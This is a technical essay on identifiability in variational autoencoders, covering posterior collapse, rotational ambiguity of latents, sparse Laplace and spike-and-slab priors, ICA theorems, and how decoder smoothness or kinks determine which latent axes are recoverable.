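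### A likelihood that is flat in the latent

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, give a condition that applies to any decoder. They call a latent variable non-identifiable, for a given data set and fitted parameters $\hat\theta$, if the likelihood is the same at every value the latent can take:

$$p(x \mid z = a;\, \hat\theta) = p(x \mid z = b;\, \hat\theta) \quad \text{for all } a, b.$$

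Their theorem states that the posterior collapses exactly when this holds. The proof is one application of Bayes' rule:

$$p(z \mid x) = p(z)\,\frac{p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}.$$

If the likelihood is flat in $z$, it equals its average $p(x)$, so the fraction $p(x \mid z)/p(x)$ is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the fraction must be 1 everywhere, so the likelihood is flat. The linear threshold is a special case, since a latent with strength $a = 0$ has a flat likelihood.

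Here $z$ is the whole code. The theorem also holds for a single latent if the latents are independent given $x$, but not in general. Suppose $x$ indicates only whether $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign. Each latent's marginal posterior then equals its prior for every $x$, even though the pair carries one bit of information about $x$ and the decoder uses both latents.

One of the paper's examples shows that a latent can collapse even when the model fits the data as well as possible. The data come from two well-separated clusters, and the model has a two-valued latent for cluster membership followed by a flexible decoder. One best-fitting solution assigns each cluster its own latent value. Another gives both latent values the same distribution, a mixture of the two clusters, so the latent collapses. Both solutions have the same likelihood.

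The theorem concerns exact posteriors. If the exact posterior has collapsed, a good approximation must collapse too, but an overly restricted encoder can produce a collapsed approximation even when the exact posterior has not collapsed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this case.

### Either problem without the other

"Non-identifiable" means something different in this theorem from what it means for rotation. Rotating a VAE replaces the likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ with $p(x \mid R^\top z)$, which varies with the code just as much as before. Rotation also preserves mutual information because it is invertible, so $I(x; Rz) = I(x; z)$. The latents of a rotated model are identifiable in Wang and colleagues' sense, even though the data cannot determine the rotation.

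The linear model with noise variance 0.5 and a diagonal encoder covers all four combinations.

| Data variances | Posterior variances | Collapsed latents | Rotation that leaves the ELBO unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0.125, 0.5 | None | None |
| 4, 4 | 0.125, 0.125 | None | Any |
| 4, 1, 0.3 | 0.125, 0.5, 1 | Third | None |
| 4, 4, 0.3 | 0.125, 0.125, 1 | Third | Any within the first two latents |

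The last column does not count reorderings and sign flips of the axes. "None" is correct there because unequal posterior variances select particular axes. The likelihood alone allows every rotation in all four rows.

The two problems interact. In the third row, rotating the first latent into the collapsed one by 45 degrees would leave the likelihood unchanged and give both latents an exact posterior variance of 0.56. Neither would look collapsed, although the code would contain no more information. Rotation can therefore change the number of collapsed latents without changing the number of uninformative directions. With a diagonal encoder, this rotation would lower the ELBO by 0.46 nats per input, so uninformative directions tend to line up with individual latents.

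### Preventing collapse leaves the axes free

Since a flat likelihood causes collapse, Wang and colleagues prevent collapse by making the decoder one-to-one. Their decoder applies one invertible map to the code, pads the result with zeros to reach the dimension of the data, and applies a second invertible map. Both are Brenier maps, meaning gradients of convex functions, which neural networks can represent. Training takes more computation because it has to differentiate through those gradients.

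On Fashion-MNIST, the share of active units rose from 0.1 in an ordinary VAE to 1.0, and the test log-likelihood improved from −258.8 to −242.3. On Yelp reviews, the share rose from 0 to 0.7. The share can still be below 1 because a one-to-one decoder rules out a flat likelihood but not a nearly flat one. For example, a decoder that outputs $0.001z$ is one-to-one, but its latent is effectively collapsed at ordinary noise levels.

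This remedy does not determine the latent axes. A one-to-one decoder stays one-to-one if its input is rotated first, and the Brenier construction allows some of these rotations. In the linear case with two latents and two outputs, the construction can represent any matrix with distinct, positive real eigenvalues, because such a matrix is a product of two symmetric positive definite ones. This includes the decoder $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and the same decoder with its input rotated by less than about 19 degrees. All these versions have the same likelihood and no collapsed latents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may remain non-identifiable even though its latents are identifiable.

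Other remedies also target the amount of information in the code. "Free bits" ignores the gradient of a latent's divergence once the divergence falls below a set minimum. Delta-VAEs choose families of priors and posteriors that can never coincide. Neither requirement depends on the true features, so a code can satisfy either one even if every latent is a blend of those features.

### Equal variances would bring the rotation back

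One recent remedy may even weaken the preference for particular axes. In Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, the diagnosis is that training splits the latents into a group with small posterior variances and a group drifting towards 1. The proposed cure pulls them back together. Training samples codes with the noise raised to a power,

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j^{\lambda_j}\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 1,$$

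while the KL term still uses $\sigma_j^2$. For $\sigma_j < 1$, the decoder receives less noise than the KL term charges for.

On binarised MNIST with 30 latents, the number of active units rose from 14 to 29, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 339 to all 512. The reported fit deserves more caution, because the modified objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood. In the strongest MNIST setting, with $\sigma_j$ near 0.4, the objective subtracts a divergence that is about 1.3 nats per latent smaller than that of the distribution the codes come from, or 39 nats in total. The reported negative log-likelihood improved by 19 nats. If the test score also subtracts the smaller divergence, the true ELBO may have worsened. Demisse reports that strong settings degrade samples drawn from the prior.

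If an encoder must use one shared variance for all latents, its covariance is a multiple of the identity. Rotation doesn't change this covariance, so the ELBO is the same at every angle. For data variances of 4 and 1 and noise variance 0.5, the best shared variance is 0.2, and the ELBO is 0.22 nats below the log-likelihood. An ordinary diagonal encoder has no such gap at the preferred axes, and its largest gap, at 45 degrees, is also 0.22 nats. Sharing the variance therefore removes the preference by lowering the ELBO at every other angle to its value at 45 degrees.

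The λ-VAE comes close to this situation. Its rule for choosing the exponents sets $\sigma_j^{2\lambda_j}$ to the same constant for every latent above a small cutoff, so the decoder receives equally strong noise along each of these axes. If the equality held for every input, it would restore the rotational freedom that unequal variances remove, because one could rotate the means and the decoder together without changing any $\sigma_j$ or the value of the objective.

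This conclusion is an inference from the formulas, since Demisse did not test rotation or axis alignment. The equality is also only approximate in practice, because $\sigma_j$ varies between inputs while each exponent follows its running average. One could test the conclusion directly by training both kinds of VAE from several seeds on features of clearly unequal strength and comparing how consistently each recovers the same axes.

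## When does a sparse prior fix the axes?

With a linear decoder, a Laplace or spike-and-slab prior fixes the axes up to order and sign, as long as the true features are non-Gaussian and the model has no more latents than the data have dimensions. With a nonlinear decoder, whether the prior fixes the axes depends on which functions the decoder can compute. A Laplace prior fixes them if the decoder is smooth enough but can leave them free if the decoder is a ReLU network. Some spike-and-slab priors fix the axes with a ReLU decoder but can leave them free with a smooth one.

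### The linear ICA theorem

Let $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are linearly independent and the latents are independent with unit variance. If at most one latent is Gaussian, any other linear model with independent, unit-variance latents and the same data distribution has the same latents up to order and sign. Comon (1994) built ICA on this result in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*. His proof relied on a theorem from factor analysis that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953 (Pavan and Miranda, 2018, *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*).

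The Darmois–Skitovich theorem concerns two weighted sums of the same independent variables:

$$u = \sum_j a_j z_j, \qquad v = \sum_j b_j z_j.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are independent, then every $z_j$ that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

The proof of the ICA result starts from two sets of independent, unit-variance latents that span the same space. They differ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, so $z' = Rz$. If column $j$ of $R$ has at least two nonzero entries, then at least two of the new latents contain $z_j$, and because the new latents are independent, $z_j$ must be Gaussian. The column of a non-Gaussian latent therefore has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. If exactly one latent is Gaussian, its column must be orthogonal to all the others, so it also has a single nonzero entry. If two of ten latents are Gaussian, those two can rotate into each other while the other eight stay fixed.

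Hyvärinen and colleagues give a shorter proof that shows why the Gaussian is the exception. A version of it uses the characteristic function $\varphi_j(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{itz_j}]$ and its logarithm $\psi_j$. For $z' = Rz$, the matrix of second derivatives of the log characteristic function at $t$ is

$$R\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\psi_1''(u_1), \dots, \psi_m''(u_m)\big)\,R^\top, \qquad u = R^\top t.$$

If the new latents are independent, this matrix is diagonal at every $t$. For a standard Gaussian, $\psi''$ is −1 everywhere, so the product is $-I$ whatever $R$ is, and the condition rules out nothing. For a unit-scale Laplace latent, $\psi''(t) = -2(1 - t^2)/(1 + t^2)^2$, which varies with $t$. We can therefore pick a $t$ at which the middle matrix has distinct entries. Its eigenvectors are then unique up to order and sign, which leaves only signed permutations for $R$. (The same argument with log-densities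 requires continuous second derivatives, which the Laplace density lacks at its peak.)

VAE decoders also add noise. Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the axes are still identifiable under Gaussian noise with any covariance if the latents are "Gaussian-free", meaning that none equals another variable plus independent Gaussian noise. Laplace latents qualify, and so do spike-and-slab latents with exact zeros. A spike-and-slab latent with a narrow Gaussian spike does not, because it equals one with exact zeros plus a little Gaussian noise. If the noise covariance is unknown, we cannot distinguish the width of that spike from decoder noise using the data. But we can move the spike's width into the noise term and apply the theorem to what remains, so the directions of the columns of $A$ are still determined.

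### What a rotation costs under a sparse prior

The joint density of a Laplace prior depends on the code only through the sum of absolute values, $\|z\|_1 = \sum_j |z_j|$. Among rotations, only signed permutations preserve this sum. To see this, apply $R$ to a code with a single active latent of size 1. The result is a column $r$ of $R$, whose squared entries add up to 1. If its absolute values also add up to 1, then

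$$1 = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|\Big)^2 = \sum_i r_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne k} |r_i||r_k| = 1 + \sum_{i \ne k} |r_i||r_k|,$$

so all the products are zero and only one entry can be nonzero.

For two unit-scale Laplace latents and no noise, the average log-likelihood lost through a rotation is $\mathbb{E}\|Rz\|_1 - \mathbb{E}\|z\|_1$. The second expectation is 2. At 45 degrees,

$$\|Rz\|_1 = \frac{|z_1 - z_2| + |z_1 + z_2|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(|z_1|, |z_2|).$$

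The larger of two such absolute values averages 1.5, so the first expectation is 2.12 and the loss is 0.12 nats per data point, compared with zero under a Gaussian prior. Over 100 data points, the loss adds up to about 12 nats, which is enough to rule out the rotated model.

Excess kurtosis, $\mathbb{E}[z^4]/\mathbb{E}[z^2]^2 - 3$ for a variable with mean zero, measures the same effect without referring to a prior. It is 0 for a Gaussian, 3 for a Laplace variable and 27 for a spike-and-slab variable that is active 10% of the time with a Gaussian slab. Rotating two latents with the same excess kurtosis by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies their excess kurtosis by $\cos^4\varphi + \sin^4\varphi$.

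| Rotation | Likelihood lost, two Laplace latents (nats) | Excess kurtosis, Laplace | Excess kurtosis, spike-and-slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 10° | 0.02 | 2.8 | 25.4 |
| 22.5° | 0.07 | 2.3 | 20.3 |
| 45° | 0.12 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 3 | 27 |

A mixture of independent variables looks more Gaussian than the variables themselves, which is the intuition behind the central limit theorem. ICA algorithms therefore search for the least Gaussian directions in the data. Kurtosis is only one measure of non-Gaussianity, and Forré points out that the latents must be non-Gaussian for identifiability but need not have nonzero kurtosis.

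With exact zeros and no noise, a spike-and-slab prior rules out rotations even more firmly. If each of two latents is active 10% of the time, 18% of codes have one active latent and lie exactly on an axis. Any rotation other than a signed permutation moves these codes off the axes, into a region where the prior places only 1% of its probability, for codes with both latents active. The likelihood loss is infinite without decoder noise and finite with it.

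### A sparse prior cannot make up for Gaussian features

These calculations assume that the true features follow the sparse distribution. Suppose instead that they are Gaussian and we fit a Laplace prior. The rotated features have the same distribution as the original ones, so $\mathbb{E}\|Rz\|_1$ is the same for every $R$ and all rotations fit equally well. A training run will still return some set of axes, because on a finite sample one rotation always looks slightly sparser than the rest by chance. A researcher who inspects only the fitted latents cannot tell that the choice was arbitrary.

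In the opposite mismatch, the features are Laplace but the prior is Gaussian. The likelihood of a linear model then depends on the data only through their means and covariances, so fitting the model doesn't use the kurtosis that would reveal the axes. Comon makes the same point about PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order.

A sparse prior can also favour the wrong axes. Suppose two independent features are uniform between −1 and 1, which gives them lighter tails than a Gaussian. The average absolute value of each is 0.5, but after a 45-degree rotation it falls to 0.47. Once the decoder has rescaled the latents to suit each case, the average log density under a Laplace prior is therefore 0.12 nats higher for the rotated features than for the true ones. These data contain the information needed to find the true axes, because uniform variables are not Gaussian, but the Laplace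 prior favours the wrong ones because it assumes heavy tails. Anyone who chooses a sparse prior to get interpretable latents is assuming that the features are sparse, which is an empirical claim.

### How kinks defeat the impossibility construction

The impossibility theorem for unrestricted decoders covers Laplace priors, since one can transform the latents to Gaussians, rotate them and transform them back. In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) found a broad class of nonlinear decoders that cannot undo this map. These decoders are real analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and networks with tanh, softplus or GELU activations are real analytic, but networks with ReLU activations are not, because ReLU has a corner at zero.

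The construction fails for real analytic decoders because it uses the prior's cumulative distribution function. For a Laplace latent, this function is $\tfrac12 e^{z}$ below zero and $1 - \tfrac12 e^{-z}$ above it. Its slope is continuous at zero, but its second derivative jumps from ½ to −½. A decoder that undoes the entangling map has to reproduce that jump, which a real analytic function cannot do.

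To rule out every other map as well, Manring and Huang prove the following. Let $h$ be a real analytic map with a real analytic inverse, and let the entries of $z$ be independent with the same density $\rho$. Suppose that the entries of $h(z)$ are also independent with density $\rho$. If $\log\rho$ consists of finitely many real analytic pieces whose slopes differ wherever two of them meet, and there is at least one such kink, then $h$ is a signed permutation, possibly with a shift. (There is also a technical condition on how the pieces extend near the middle of the density, which excludes densities like $e^{-\sqrt{|z|}}$.)

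For a Laplace prior the proof is short. Because $h$ preserves the distribution, the change-of-variables formula gives

$$\sum_i |h_i(z)| - \sum_i |z_i| = \log|\det J_h(z)|.$$

1. The right-hand side is real analytic, so the left-hand side must be too. But $|z_i|$ has a kink all along the surface $z_i = 0$, and only a kink in some $|h_l(z)|$ can cancel it. Since $|h_l|$ has kinks only where $h_l = 0$, the new latent $h_l$ must be zero wherever $z_i$ is.
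2. We can then write $h_l(z) = z_i\,r(z)$, where $r$ is real analytic and never zero near the surface.
3. Close to that surface, the terms that might have a kink add up to $|z_i|\,(|r(z)| - 1)$. This product is real analytic only if the factor $|r(z)| - 1$ is zero. So $r$ is 1 or −1, and $h_l$ equals $z_i$ up to sign.

Analyticity matters in the last step because a real analytic function that is constant near the surface is constant everywhere. A map that was only smooth (infinitely differentiable) could leave all codes near the axes unchanged and still swirl those in the middle of a quadrant.

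Whether the theorem applies to a spike-and-slab prior depends on the prior's shape. It applies to a mixture of a narrow and a broad Laplace distribution, because the density has a kink at zero. A mixture of a narrow and a broad Gaussian has a real analytic density with no kink, so the impossibility construction still works with a real analytic map, and the prior does not fix the axes. The theorem does not cover a prior whose spike consists of exact zeros, because that prior has no density.

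### Tests on synthetic data

Manring and Huang tested the theorem with normalizing flows, invertible networks trained on the exact likelihood instead of the ELBO. They generated independent sources and mixed them in one of two ways. Mixture A multiplies the sources by a random matrix and then passes each output through its own curved function. Mixture B is a three-layer invertible network with softplus activations. The table gives the MCC for Laplace sources, averaged over five data sets of 10,000 points.

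| Activation in the flow | Real analytic? | 5 latents, A | 5 latents, B | 10 latents, A | 10 latents, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Yes | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 0.895 | 0.925 | 0.842 | 0.895 |
| Softplus | Yes | 0.833 | 0.916 | 0.765 | 0.859 |
| Leaky hard tanh | No | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.448 | 0.502 |
| Leaky ReLU | No | 0.143 | 0.067 | 0.257 | 0.192 |

The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but the leaky ReLU scores are too low for rotation to explain. Any rotation of five latents scores at least $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. A score of 0.07 means the learned latents have almost no linear relationship to the true ones. Either the network mixed them in a strongly nonlinear way or it failed to fit the data. Manring and Huang report no likelihoods for these runs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from non-identifiability and how much from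 poor training.

In a second experiment, they kept tanh activations and varied the source distribution, always giving the model the correct one. Each run used 5,000 points.

| Source distribution | Kink? | 15 latents, A | 15 latents, B | 25 latents, A | 25 latents, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Yes | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.953 | 0.916 |
| Mixture of two Laplace | Yes | 0.937 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.904 |
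| Gaussian | No | 0.514 | 0.503 | 0.417 | 0.423 |
| Gamma | No | 0.511 | 0.442 | 0.432 | 0.399 |
| Triangular | Yes | 0.453 | 0.461 | 0.385 | 0.395 |
| Truncated Laplace | Yes | 0.484 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.394 |

The Gaussian scores are about what a random rotation would produce, roughly 0.5 with 15 latents and 0.4 with 25. Gamma sources are skewed and would be identifiable under linear ICA, but the flow did not recover them. Non-Gaussian sources are therefore not enough for identifiability when the decoder is flexible.

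Recovery failed in the last two rows even though they satisfy the theorem's conditions. Manring and Huang expected this because both distributions have bounded support. On a bounded region, real analytic functions can approximate any smooth function arbitrarily closely, including the entangling map that the theorem excludes. However, the truncated and triangular models also had an extra tanh at the output to keep the latents in range, so they differed from the ordinary Laplace model in both network and distribution.

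### Near-ties that the theorem allows

The approximation problem also affects the Laplace distribution, although Manring and Huang state that distributions with unbounded support avoid it. Replacing $|z|$ in the Laplace density with $\sqrt{z^2 + \epsilon^2}$ rounds off the kink over a width of about $\epsilon$. The rounded density is real analytic, so the Gaussianise-and-rotate construction gives a real analytic map that preserves this density and mixes the latents thoroughly.

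Now apply that map to latents that really are Laplace. The resulting latents are no longer exactly Laplace, but the average log-likelihood of the entangled model falls by at most

$$m\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{z^2 + \epsilon^2} - |z|\big].$$

For two latents and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.0005 nats. The penalty for an ordinary 45-degree rotation is more than 200 times as large. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.03 nats. The theorem therefore rules out exact ties between the true latents and entangled ones, but it allows arbitrarily close ties. Telling the two apart would take at least thousands of data points.

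The flows in the experiments nonetheless recovered the true Laplace sources, plausibly because the entangling map for such a peaked distribution is contorted and training favoured the simpler solution. That would be an inductive bias of the network rather than a consequence of the theorem. The Gamma sources, with an excess kurtosis of 1.2, were much closer to Gaussian, so their entangling map was closer to a plain rotation and easier to learn.

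The experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from the one based on kinks, because none of their source distributions was both strongly sparse and free of kinks. Rerunning the Laplace experiment with the rounded density would help. If recovery stayed near 0.95, sparsity would explain the recovery, and the kink would matter mainly for the proof.

### Agreement between runs on stock returns

Manring and Huang also fitted flows to the daily returns of 15 large companies, including Apple, Chevron and Pfizer, from January 1999 to August 2026. With no true sources to compare against, they trained ten models from different seeds and computed the MCC for each of the 45 pairs. The average was 0.871 with a Laplace prior and 0.516 with a Gaussian one, again close to what unrelated rotations of 15 latents would give. Exponential and Gamma priors scored 0.447 and 0.492.

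The Laplace prior made the latents more reproducible. However, the experiment did not include linear ICA as a baseline, and even linear ICA might find stable axes in stock returns because they have heavy tails. The shared axes could also be wrong, because market turmoil tends to raise the volatility of many stocks on the same days, which independent latents cannot capture.

### ReLU decoders and mixture priors

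For a Laplace prior with a ReLU decoder there is an exact counterexample, which does not depend on poor training. Codes with the same $\|z\|_1$ lie on a diamond. Slide every point along its diamond by half the length of a side. For codes with $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge 0$, the slide is

$$(z_1, z_2) \;\to\; \left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{2},\; \frac{z_1 + 3z_2}{2}\right),$$

and similar formulas apply in the other seven sectors of the plane. The new entries add up to $z_1 + z_2$, as the old ones did, and the determinant is 1, so the slide preserves the joint Laplace density exactly. It also sends $(2, 0)$, where one feature is active, to $(1, 1)$. The formulas agree at the borders between sectors, which makes the slide continuous and piecewise linear. A ReLU network can compute it and its inverse, so the decoder can absorb it at no cost in likelihood.

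The affine guarantee of Kivva and colleagues for ReLU decoders uses a mixture of Gaussians as the prior instead. To narrow the ambiguity from affine maps to reordering, rescaling and shifts, they also require the latents to be independent within each mixture component, and the ratio of variances between some two components to be different for every latent. Components with variances $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 1)$ meet the variance condition, because the ratios are 4 and 1. This resembles the two-segment recording in the discussion of iVAE, except that nobody observes which component a data point came from.

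A spike-and-slab prior made from a narrow and a broad Gaussian is a mixture of this kind, with one component for each combination of active latents. If all latents share the same two widths, each latent's variance ratio between any two components can take only three values, so the condition fails with more than three latents. The weaker guarantee still leaves only affine maps, and the linear ICA theorem then reduces these to signed permutations because the latents are independent and non-Gaussian. Kivva and colleagues also allow components with zero variance, so a prior with exact zeros and a Gaussian slab also qualifies.

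The table shows which maps remain for two or more latents, assuming a one-to-one decoder and features that follow the prior. If the decoder could compute any function, none of these priors would fix the axes.

| Prior | Linear decoder | ReLU decoder | Real analytic decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Rotations | Rotations | Rotations and some curved maps |
| Narrow Gaussian spike, broad Gaussian slab | Signed permutations | Signed permutations | Some curved maps that mix latents |
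| Laplace | Signed permutations | Some piecewise linear maps that mix latents | Signed permutations |

In both successful nonlinear cases, either the prior or the decoder has kinks, but not both. A map that mixed the latents would have to create or remove a kink in a way the decoder does not allow.

In practice the distinction is less sharp, because a softplus unit with large weights is almost a ReLU and a ReLU network with many pieces is almost smooth. Manring and Huang raise this objection against the result of Kivva and colleagues as well as their own. They conclude that a researcher who relies on a flexible network to approximate any process cannot also expect identifiability without substantive knowledge of the true generating function. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists other restrictions researchers have used, such as requiring the decoder to preserve local distances,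 be close to linear, or sum separate contributions from each latent. Mixture A in the synthetic tests is a post-nonlinear mixture, another type on that list, so it is an easier case than a general nonlinear decoder.

Kivva and colleagues' tests support the theory in small models. They ran 50 simulations with a one-layer ReLU decoder and a mixture of two or three Gaussians, a setup simple enough to compute the likelihood by numerical integration. The true parameters were always the unique best fit. On handwritten digits, ten runs of a larger VAE with ReLU activations agreed less well, with an average MCC of 0.70, or 0.91 on a weaker version of the score. On the stock returns, Manring and Huang's piecewise affine flows with mixture priors reached only 0.480. They take this as evidence that the data violate the assumptions, but their leaky ReLU flows did badly even on synthetic data, so training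 difficulties could also be responsible.

A prior can also fix the order of the latents. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) gives every latent its own Gaussian mixture prior. If these priors all differ, swapping two latents pairs each with the other's prior, which changes the training objective.

### What the ELBO does to the guarantee

These theorems concern the likelihood. Manring and Huang acknowledge that a VAE trains on the ELBO, and that nobody has worked out how the gap between the two affects identifiability. Apart from one VAE for face images, their experiments used flows, which have no such gap.

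In the earlier linear example, two equally strong features have directions 60 degrees apart, and a Gaussian prior with a diagonal encoder leads to an even blend and an MCC of 0.71. If the features and the prior are both Laplace instead, and there is very little noise, the diagonal encoder lowers the ELBO of the true latents by 0.14 nats, because their columns are not perpendicular. The prior lowers the ELBO of the even blend by 0.12 nats, so the blend still has the higher ELBO.

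The best solution is a compromise between them, with decoder columns about 72 degrees apart instead of 60 and a total penalty of 0.09 nats. Each latent has a correlation of 0.99 with its feature, so the sparse prior has removed nearly all of the mixing. More data would not remove the small bias that remains, but an encoder that could represent correlations between latents would.

This calculation also shows how training could get stuck. If the decoder can only rotate the latents, the even blend is a local optimum, and rotating towards the true features lowers the ELBO before raising it. To avoid that drop, the decoder must also change the angle between its columns.

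Both theorems require a one-to-one decoder, so there can be no more latents than observed dimensions. Manring and Huang note that this excludes sparse autoencoders, even though they use a similar penalty. Kivva and colleagues think identifiability is unlikely when there are more latents than observed dimensions, unless one makes stronger assumptions or accepts a weaker guarantee.

### Letting the model learn the prior

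Since a badly chosen prior can favour the wrong axes, it is tempting to let the model learn the prior from the data. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study this for binary data such as test answers or black-and-white pixels. Each of $p$ observed variables equals 1 with probability

$$P(x_j = 1 \mid z) = g(\beta_j + \alpha_j^\top z),$$

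where $g$ is a known increasing function such as the logistic, and the prior on $z$ can be almost any distribution. This matches a VAE decoder with a single layer. To remove stretching and shearing, they require the latents to have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix.

With a finite number $p$ of binary variables, the parameters are almost never exactly identifiable, even if we ignore rotations. There are only $2^p$ possible data points, so the data distribution consists of finitely many probabilities, while the prior has infinitely many degrees of freedom. For almost any parameters, a change in the prior can offset a slight change in the decoder and leave all those probabilities the same. This remains true if we fix any finite number of the prior's moments.

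This ambiguity shrinks quickly as the number of variables grows. Under conditions such as bounded weights and a prior without heavy tails, Cui and Xu prove that two models with the same data distribution have decoder weights that differ, after the best rotation, by at most

$$C\exp\{-c\,(\log p)^2\},$$

which falls faster than any power of $p$. The constants $C$ and $c$ are unknown, so the bound gives no figure for an image of a given size. Their tail condition also excludes Laplace priors, whose tails are too heavy, although it allows a spike-and-slab prior with a Gaussian slab.

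A freely learned prior does not reduce the rotational ambiguity. If the true features are sparse and independent, the prior can learn their distribution in any orientation, and the decoder rotates to match. The learned prior would have visible spokes along the true feature directions, but nothing would align them with the latent axes. Cui and Xu note that independence and non-Gaussianity commonly resolve this ambiguity in ICA. A prior flexible enough to represent dependent latents no longer enforces independence, so for fixing the axes it is better to learn a separate distribution for each latent and keep the latents independent.

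## How are sparse-prior autoencoders built, and what have they recovered?

Training a VAE with a sparse prior requires a new formula for the divergence term and a way to sample from the encoder that suits the prior and still lets gradients through. Both are easy for a Laplace prior but harder for a spike-and-slab prior with exact zeros, because the encoder then has to switch each latent on or off for every input, and that discrete choice has no useful gradient.

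### Laplace priors

The simplest design gives the encoder the same shape as the prior. For each input it outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a scale $b_j$ for every latent, and training samples the code by adding Laplace noise of that scale to the mean. If the prior has scale $b$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{|\mu_j|}{b} + \frac{b_j}{b}\,e^{-|\mu_j|/b_j} - 1 - \log\frac{b_j}{b}\right).$$

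The first two terms are the average absolute value of the latent, divided by $b$, and the rest comes from the entropies.

One can also keep the usual Gaussian encoder and change only the prior. The divergence still has a closed form:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}|z_j|}{b} + \log 2b - \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_j^2)\right),$$

$$\mathbb{E}|z_j| = \sigma_j\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu_j^2/2\sigma_j^2} + \mu_j\big(2\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma_j) - 1\big).$$

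The table compares the cost of one latent, in nats, when the prior has variance 1 and the encoder's standard deviation is 0.1.

| Encoder mean | Gaussian prior, Gaussian encoder | Laplace prior, Laplace encoder | Laplace prior, Gaussian encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 3.81 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 9.81 | 6.96 | 6.89 |

Compared with a Gaussian prior, a Laplace prior assigns higher density to values near zero and very large values, and lower density to moderate ones, so it favours codes with a few large entries. But it doesn't produce exact zeros. When $|\mu_j|$ is much smaller than $b_j$, the penalty grows with $\mu_j^2$, so its pull towards zero weakens as the mean approaches zero. The absolute-value penalty of a sparse autoencoder pulls equally hard however close the value is to zero.

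A Gaussian encoder can never match a Laplace prior exactly. Its smallest possible divergence from the prior is 0.048 nats per latent, reached with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1.25b$. A latent that carries no information therefore still has a divergence of at least 0.048 nats, so the cutoff of 0.01 nats that Lucas and colleagues used would never count it as collapsed. Counting active units by the variance of the posterior mean still works.

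With a Gaussian encoder, the divergence keeps its closed form even if the encoder has a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The absolute-value terms depend only on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, and $\tfrac12\log\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma)$ replaces the separate entropies. A full covariance matrix lets the encoder represent correlations between latents, which removes the bias towards perpendicular decoder columns that a diagonal encoder adds. It also requires more encoder outputs.

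With a linear decoder, a Laplace prior and Gaussian noise, a VAE becomes a version of sparse coding, a model of vision in which a few active neurons represent each image. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (Velychko, Damm and colleagues) derives a training objective for this model that consists entirely of entropies. *Sparse-Coding Variational Auto-Encoders* (Geadah, Barello and colleagues) pairs sparse coding's linear decoder with a neural-network encoder, which replaces the slow search for the best code of each image. The paper reports that the trained encoder inferred codes accurately and reproduced properties of neurons in the visual cortex, such as a preference for edges of one orientation. This similarity is evidence that the model resembles the brain, but it cannot show that the latents match the true features of natural images, because nobody knows what those features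 are.

### Spike-and-slab priors

A spike-and-slab encoder has three outputs per latent: a mean $\mu_j$, a variance $\sigma_j^2$ and an activation probability $\gamma_j$. With probability $\gamma_j$ the latent is on and comes from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Otherwise it is exactly zero. Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2019), in *Variational Sparse Coding*, derived the divergence between two such distributions. If the prior turns each latent on with probability $\alpha$ and has a standard normal slab, the divergence is

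$$D_{KL} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\frac{\gamma_j}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2\big) + \gamma_j\log\frac{\gamma_j}{\alpha} + (1-\gamma_j)\log\frac{1-\gamma_j}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The formula is this simple because a draw from the slab is never exactly zero, so a latent's value determines whether it was on. The divergence therefore splits into a term for the switch and the usual Gaussian term, which applies only when the latent is on. With $\alpha = 0.01$, turning a latent on for certain adds 4.6 nats before the Gaussian term is included, and leaving it off adds 0.01 nats.

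With an ordinary Gaussian encoder, training would proceed as if this prior were Gaussian. The encoder's samples are never exactly zero, so the spike would only add a constant $\log(1/\alpha)$ per latent to the divergence.

Tonolini and colleagues use a more complicated prior, made up of the encoder's distributions for a set of artificial inputs learned during training. A classifier picks one of these distributions for each data point, and an extra penalty keeps their average activation probability close to $\alpha$. Later versions, such as the one in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025), use the fixed prior in the formula.

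One way to sample the switch is to draw a uniform number between 0 and 1 and turn the latent on if the number is below $\gamma_j$. A small change in $\gamma_j$ then almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero for nearly every draw. Tonolini and colleagues replace the jump from off to on with a steep but smooth curve. A gentler curve biases the gradients because it lets latents be half on, but a steeper one makes them noisier.

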